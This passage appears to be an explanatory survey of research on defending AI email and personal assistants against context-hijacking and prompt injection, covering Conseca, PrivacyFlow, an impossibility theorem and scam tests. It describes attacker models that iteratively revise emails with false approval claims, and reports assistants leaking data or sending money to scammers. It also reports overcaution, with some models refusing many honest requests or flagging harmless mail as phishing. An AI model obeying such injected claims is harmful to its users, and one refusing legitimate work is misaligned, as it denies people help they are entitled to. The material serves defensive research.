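The last column covers one planted email, in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the assistant forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding on every task except one, in which the user had told the assistant to do whatever the urgent emails requested. A model can't separate proper requests from improper ones without reading the emails.

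Conseca is an early prototype, and a test with one planted email is little evidence of how well it would withstand determined attackers. The assistant completed two fewer tasks out of 20 with Conseca, partly because its policies blocked harmless steps like creating an empty file. Writing each policy also took a few seconds. Conseca checks actions one at a time, so it cannot allow one email but stop the assistant from sending a hundred.

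Google's platform for business agents apparently uses the design as its policy engine, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Bagdasarian teaches at the university and works part-time at Google.

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the engine without naming Conseca. Before an agent uses a tool, the engine checks whether the action matches the user's request and follows the company's rules, which administrators write in plain English. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the engine should block the email. A company could also forbid automatic refunds above $75.

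In Conseca, the published prototype, a language model writes the policy before the assistant reads any outside text, and a program without a language model enforces it. Google's commercial engine instead uses a language model to judge each action as it comes up, based on the conversation history. The history gives the judging model more information, but it may also contain an outsider's words, so a false story could influence that model as well as the assistant. Google Cloud says the engine protects against manipulation by malicious emails, but publishes no success rates in the overview. Customers pay for the tokens that the judging model uses.

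### Training a model to consider the context

Filters and policies compensate for an assistant's poor judgement about what to share. Guangchen Lan and colleagues tried to improve the judgement itself in a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, which is summarised in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). They first told models to reason explicitly about contextual integrity before deciding what to disclose. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning this requires, training on only about 700 artificial examples that covered a range of situations and norms.

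Across several model sizes and developers, the trained models disclosed substantially less of the information they should have withheld, and still completed their tasks. The improvement also carried over to PrivacyLens, an existing human-annotated test for leaks in assistants' tool use, so the models had learned more than the style of their training examples.

This training targets the mistake that SecAlign made in the email experiment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest similar rewards for the paired training they propose. The method needs no extra model during the errand, although reasoning before each disclosure takes time. But it gives no guarantee, because the assistant still has all the data and a false story can mislead it. Abdelnabi and colleagues see their firewalls as compatible with such training, because the firewalls do not depend on how well the assistant reasons.

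### PrivacyFlow

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, combine explicit reasoning with AirGapAgent's separation of planning from action. Before the assistant acts, a chain of model calls works out what it should share:

- It rates how sensitive each piece of data is, and notes whom it concerns, where it came from and why somebody collected it.
- It estimates what each recipient already knows, and what they could infer by combining that with the new information.
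- It checks whether each transfer suits the setting the data came from.
- It approves the plan, blocks it, or asks the user. It can also require changes, such as leaving a detail out or making it less precise.

The second step addresses leaks that filters tend to miss. In one of the researchers' trials, a meeting agenda revealed to a manager that he was the subject of a confidential audit by mentioning procedure deviations and remediation actions, though it never stated this directly.

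Staab and colleagues tested PrivacyFlow on 986 sequences of office and household tasks. Each sequence usually had about six tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact came with a hidden list of the people allowed to know it. The table shows the share of sequences without a violation and the average utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No violation, ordinary | No violation, PrivacyFlow | Utility, ordinary | Utility, PrivacyFlow |
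|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.846 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.922 | 0.766 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.902 | 0.716 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.892 | 0.780 |

PrivacyFlow produced large gains that simply instructing the model to protect privacy did not. On the three models tested, the instruction changed the share of tasks without a violation by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with it. The loss of utility under PrivacyFlow varied a lot. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, most of the new failures involved no privacy problem and usually came from plans that omitted something the task required. PrivacyFlow also took 3.9 times as long with that model and used 2.9 times as many tokens.

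The main test of PrivacyFlow had no attackers, so these results do not show how well it resists context hijacking. It may not resist it well, because the assistant that carries out the plan treats the list of approved data as guidance, and no program stops it from sending something else. The planning can also go wrong when a recipient merely sounds entitled to the data. In one case, a customs broker made a broad request for technical specifications, and the system treated this as permission to send a secret formula.

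PrivacyFlow consulted the user on 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% with GPT-5.4. If every approval counts as proper permission, 98.2% of GPT-5.4's sequences had no violation and at least half the possible utility, up from 69.9%. But having to approve nine tasks out of ten defeats much of the purpose of delegating them. Another language model also played the user and accepted most proposals with little resistance, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether real people would catch a bad request.

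### Data minimisation and contextual integrity

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that AirGapAgent replaces contextual integrity with data minimisation. This matters more for the defence than for the attack, because a defence must also decide correctly which data to share in ordinary cases. The minimiser selects data based only on what a task requires, without considering the terms on which the recipient gets it.

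Bagdasarian and colleagues set the transmission principle to "per request" for every flow, so their minimiser would select the same medication list for a doctor's office that keeps it confidential and for one that plans to sell it. Minimisation can also be too strict. Someone writing to an old friend may want to share news that no task requires, and that is not improper under Nissenbaum's theory.

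The later systems address this objection to different degrees. The firewalls' rules come from recorded conversations, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that these show what people did, not what they would endorse on reflection. PrivacyFlow comes closer to the theory because it records the people involved in each flow and uses the purpose for which the data was collected as a stand-in for the transmission principle. However, its account of the norms and the lists of authorised people in its test still come from a language model.

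Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian cite the objection without disputing it, as evidence that language models still lack a deep understanding of norms. Their analysis uses all five of Nissenbaum's parameters and her test of whether an established norm should be kept. The two sides have since worked together on a 2026 paper about unsolved problems in the privacy and security of agents, whose many authors include Bagdasarian, Shvartzshnaider and Nissenbaum. According to Staab and colleagues, who cite the paper, it argues that developers should build agents to uphold contextual norms by design, and describes the problems they must still solve to do so.

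## Whether a defence can tell a false context from a true one

Limiting an assistant's data reduces what an attacker can get, but an assistant that arranges doctor's appointments still needs the medication list and has to decide who receives it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no defence can ensure this decision is always correct. An attacker can invent a situation in which an improper disclosure looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the rules in response will also block legitimate requests. An appendix to their paper states part of this argument as a theorem.

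### Two situations that look the same

Suppose someone claiming to be from a clinic writes that the user phoned this morning to book an appointment, and that the doctor needs their medication list. The user may have phoned, or an impostor may have invented the call. An assistant that cannot see the user's phone records or reach the user has the same information in both cases.

The theorem describes such cases in these terms:

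- *w* is a state of the world, including facts the assistant does not know.
- *O*(*w*) is everything the assistant has to go on after making whatever checks it can. It consists of verified evidence and claims that the assistant could not verify.
- *p* is the probability that the assistant acts, given what it has observed.

Let *w*⁺ be a state in which the disclosure is proper. Let *w*⁻ be one in which it is improper because an attacker made the unverified claims, without contradicting any verified evidence. If *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻), the assistant must act with the same probability in both, so

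P(obeys the attacker in *w*⁻) + P(refuses the honest party in *w*⁺) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of these error rates is therefore 50% or more. An assistant that always responds the same way to the same observation gets one of the two situations wrong every time.

The proof is only a few lines long and would apply to a human secretary too. More training or longer reasoning would not help, because the assistant cannot see the deciding fact. The theorem takes the relevant norm as given, so it does not establish which disclosures are proper.

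### A hundred identical requests

How much it matters that a defence refuses honest requests or obeys false ones depends on how common false requests are and how much harm each error does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 100 requests that look identical, of which 95 are honest and 5 are false. If it obeys each request with probability *p* = 0.8, on average it serves 76 of the honest requests, refuses the other 19 and obeys 4 of the false ones.

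In the table, refusing an honest request does one unit of harm. The last two columns give the total harm if obeying a false request does 10 units or 50.

| *p* | Honest, served | Honest, refused | False, obeyed | Harm at 10 units | Harm at 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 19 | 4 | 59 | 219 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 76 | 1 | 86 | 126 |
| 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 |

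The best policy is to serve everyone if a false request does 10 units of harm and to refuse everyone if it does 50. Intermediate values of *p* are never best here. If a share *q* of the requests is false, obeying one does harm *H* and refusing an honest one does harm *R*, the expected harm per request is

*p* · *q* · *H* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *q*) · *R*

This is linear in *p*, so its minimum is at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1. The assistant should act if *H*/*R* is below (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 19 when 5% of requests are false and 999 when 0.1% are. Telling a restaurant about a nut allergy probably falls below the threshold, but giving out a social security number may not.

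In practice, developers do not know *q*, and attackers can change it. An assistant that always acts will attract more fraud. Refusing at random could deter attackers if each attempt cost them something, but an email costs almost nothing, so the assistant would have to refuse nearly everyone.

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the right balance for a defence against planted commands depends on how much harm each kind of error does in a particular product. They hid questions in documents that models had to translate, edit or search for names. A model could err by answering the question or by dropping the planted text. Llama 3.3 70B answered the question 52.2% of the time and dropped the text 3.5% of the time. For the SecAlign version, the figures were 0.7% and 29.0%. Unlike the theorem's trade-off, this one is not inevitable. A translator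 can translate a question without answering it, so a better model could avoid both errors.

### When identical situations arise

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write in their abstract that an attacker can "always construct a context" that makes a blocked disclosure look legitimate, but their theorem supports a weaker claim. They acknowledge that it does not prove that indistinguishable situations exist in every deployment. Whether they do depends on what the assistant can verify, what the attacker controls, and which norm applies. If a trusted booking system could confirm the appointment, the assistant could tell the two clinics apart and the theorem would no longer apply to them.

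The argument that defences will often be unable to tell a false context from a true one is not a proof. It relies on attackers being able to invent any number of stories, while each method of verification covers only some claims. This is more persuasive for a general assistant that reads email from strangers than for a narrow product. If a hospital's assistant sends medication lists only to the hospital's own doctors through its internal system, an outsider has few ways to get the lists by lying.

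*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) cites the argument as a reason not to rely on the model's own compliance, which it calls "a moving floor". It proposes that a system outside the model should limit what an agent may do and on whose authority, so that the limits hold even if someone deceives the agent.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a separate impossibility result about programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. No such program can make every output safe if it also preserves the model's usefulness and treats similar prompts similarly. This result does not rule out better training or a different system design. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies to any training or design, but only where the assistant lacks the deciding fact.

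### A weaker guarantee

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a weaker security guarantee that developers can prove. It compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in outside text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an injection reveals only what an outsider could also learn from the imaginary agent.

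Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool an injection could use as soon as it reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that the plan is already fixed by then and that each injection triggers a single action, so it does not cover agents that choose every step as they go. The restriction also blocks legitimate actions, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a stranger's message cannot reply to it.

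In one of Dongol's examples, a user lets the assistant send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who obtains the calendar through an injection learns nothing extra, because they could have got it by requesting a meeting. Dongol counts this as secure, although the assistant did something the user had not authorised. The guarantee is compatible with the impossibility argument because it does not require the assistant to recognise someone who only pretends to want a meeting.

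### Confirming who is asking

A digital signature can prove that a message came from a particular account, but a defence may need to verify something else. In the refund example, an employee's signature would show who sent the email, but the assistant would need evidence that the department head had approved the refund.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes how AI agents can give each other such evidence. An agent holds a signed token that states what it may do, and it can pass part of that authority to another agent. Before accepting a request, the system checks every signature in the chain, whether any step widened the authority, and whether anyone has revoked it. An attacker who only writes that somebody gave approval has no valid token.

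Somebody has to issue these tokens and write rules about who may delegate to whom. A company can do this internally, but a restaurant or small clinic may not have such a system, and an assistant that ignored everyone without a token would turn away many honest people. Confirming a sender's identity also does not prove that their purpose is honest. A real clinic could request more than it needs, and a fraudster who takes over its account could send requests that pass every check.

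### Asking the user

The user often knows the missing fact, such as whether they booked an appointment, but they may be busy or asleep. Frequent questions also undo the benefit of delegating, as happened in the test of PrivacyFlow on GPT-5.4.

Protection also depends on what the user approves. Dongol compares an assistant that asks for permission to send an email with one that asks for approval of the exact message. With general permission, an injection can make the assistant send private data. Exact approval prevents this because the system will send only the approved text. An attacker who can time the assistant's actions could still learn whether the private data matched that text, but this is a much smaller leak.

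Exact approval requires the user to read each message, however, and a user who believes the fake clinic will still approve the medication list.

### Checking records and contacts

An assistant can also look for evidence itself. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 simulated scams in Chinese and English. In each, an impostor, such as a supposed relative, tried to get an assistant to transfer money or reveal login details. The assistant could phone the user's contacts, search the web and look up records. In half of the scams, these checks would have exposed the lie. In a quarter, contacts were unreachable and searches were blocked. In the remaining quarter, accomplices answered the assistant's calls and messages and confirmed the impostor's story.

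The scams succeeded much more often when the checks were unavailable. He and colleagues conclude that access to verification is the main defence, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of verification, because the impostors in the harder scams also knew more about the user.

Assistants seldom checked claims, even when they could. On the Chinese tasks, they verified an average of about 14.5% of the claims that needed checking, and the best model verified 31.6%. Checking can also make things worse if the attacker controls the answers. In one English scam, DeepSeek V4 Pro consulted all five available sources, received false confirmation from accomplices, and sent $6,550.

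He et al. also gave the assistants 40 honest requests in each language. Every check was available and confirmed that the request was genuine. GPT-5.4, one of the hardest models to deceive on the Chinese tasks, refused 45.0% of the honest Chinese requests and completed only 27.5%. The impossibility argument does not justify these refusals, because the assistant could have confirmed that the requests were honest.

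The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for checking claims and for carrying out honest requests. The success rate of the Chinese scams fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The trained model still completed 87.5% of the honest requests, and it verified and then completed 77.5% of the total. The untrained model had completed them all but verified only 12.5%. Changing *p* only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, whereas checking gives the assistant new evidence and can greatly reduce fraud with little inconvenience to honest people.

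However, checks take time and require access to contacts, messages and financial records. This access conflicts with data minimisation unless a separate system runs the check and returns only the result to the assistant. Such a system could confirm that an appointment exists without showing the assistant the rest of the calendar.

### An attacker who revises the email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant without these checks. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its user had not authorised it to send anything. A second copy of the model acted as the attacker, writing emails with false claims of permission and revising them based on the assistant's replies. The attacker made three separate attempts in each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 emails per attempt.

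The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, whereas fixed emails, written without feedback from the assistant, had succeeded only 0.67% of the time. The number of tries explains only part of this difference. If each of 45 emails had an independent 0.67% chance, at least one would succeed about 26% of the time. The attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so its emails were also much more convincing than the fixed ones.

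The researchers then sent the best emails to assistants running on other models, without revising them further.

| Model | Success rate of emails developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% |

An attacker could therefore refine an email on one model and send it to someone who uses another. A limit on repeated messages would not stop this, because the victim's assistant might receive only one.

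A fixed test covers only one set of emails, but an attacker can keep looking for an email that works. So even a 0.67% attack success rate gives little assurance if the remaining weaknesses are easy to find.

Claude recognised that the claim of approval in one of the fixed emails came from the sender, but after the attacker revised the email, Claude mistook the claim for the user's own instruction. This was an error of judgement and does not prove that the situations were indistinguishable. The user's real request reached the assistant separately, so an assistant that accepted permission only from that request would have resisted every email, but it would also have ignored permission that users really had given in an earlier message.

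In a related test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker to use only persuasive arguments, such as the harm a delay might cause, and not to invent approval. These emails rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. The attacker sometimes claimed approval anyway, so the researchers treat the result as exploratory. It suggests that Claude was better at resisting bad arguments than at detecting false facts.

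The 96.7% figure comes from one simulated assistant under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacking model knew the assistant's instructions, which were the same as in the paired-email test and did not let the assistant consult the user. The assistant had no other protection, such as a policy restricting recipients. Any unauthorised email again counted as a successful attack, whether or not it revealed private data.

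### Newer models

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found a similar gap between fixed and adapted emails in some newer models but not in others. It tested six email assistants on phishing emails from public collections, and all six handled every email safely. A model then adapted new emails to each assistant's weaknesses. In the table, "handled safely" means that the assistant reported, archived or ignored the email, or unsubscribed from the sender.

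| Model | Adapted emails handled safely | Adapted emails complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also resisted all the phishing emails that the researchers had adapted to the other five models. This is encouraging, but each set contained only about a dozen emails, and a model that resists all twelve could still have a true failure rate of up to about 22%. The test was also easier in one respect than deciding whether to share a medication list, because the emails asked for things like passwords and access keys, which an assistant should hardly ever give to a correspondent.

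GPT-5.6 never complied with a phishing email either, although the researchers had not adapted any to it. But it reported between 12.5% and 56% of the harmless emails as phishing, depending on the set. These rates are rough because each set had only eight or nine harmless emails, but they suggest that part of the model's safety may have come from reporting emails too readily.

The same may be true of GPT-6, which He and colleagues tested only on the Chinese scams. Scams succeeded against it 16.9% of the time, the lowest rate among the 11 models, but this rose to 42.5% when the impostor also explicitly instructed the assistant to ignore its rules. In the ordinary scams, it verified only 13.8% of the claims that called for checking, so He and colleagues suggest that it relied on general caution. They did not measure how many honest requests it would refuse as a result.
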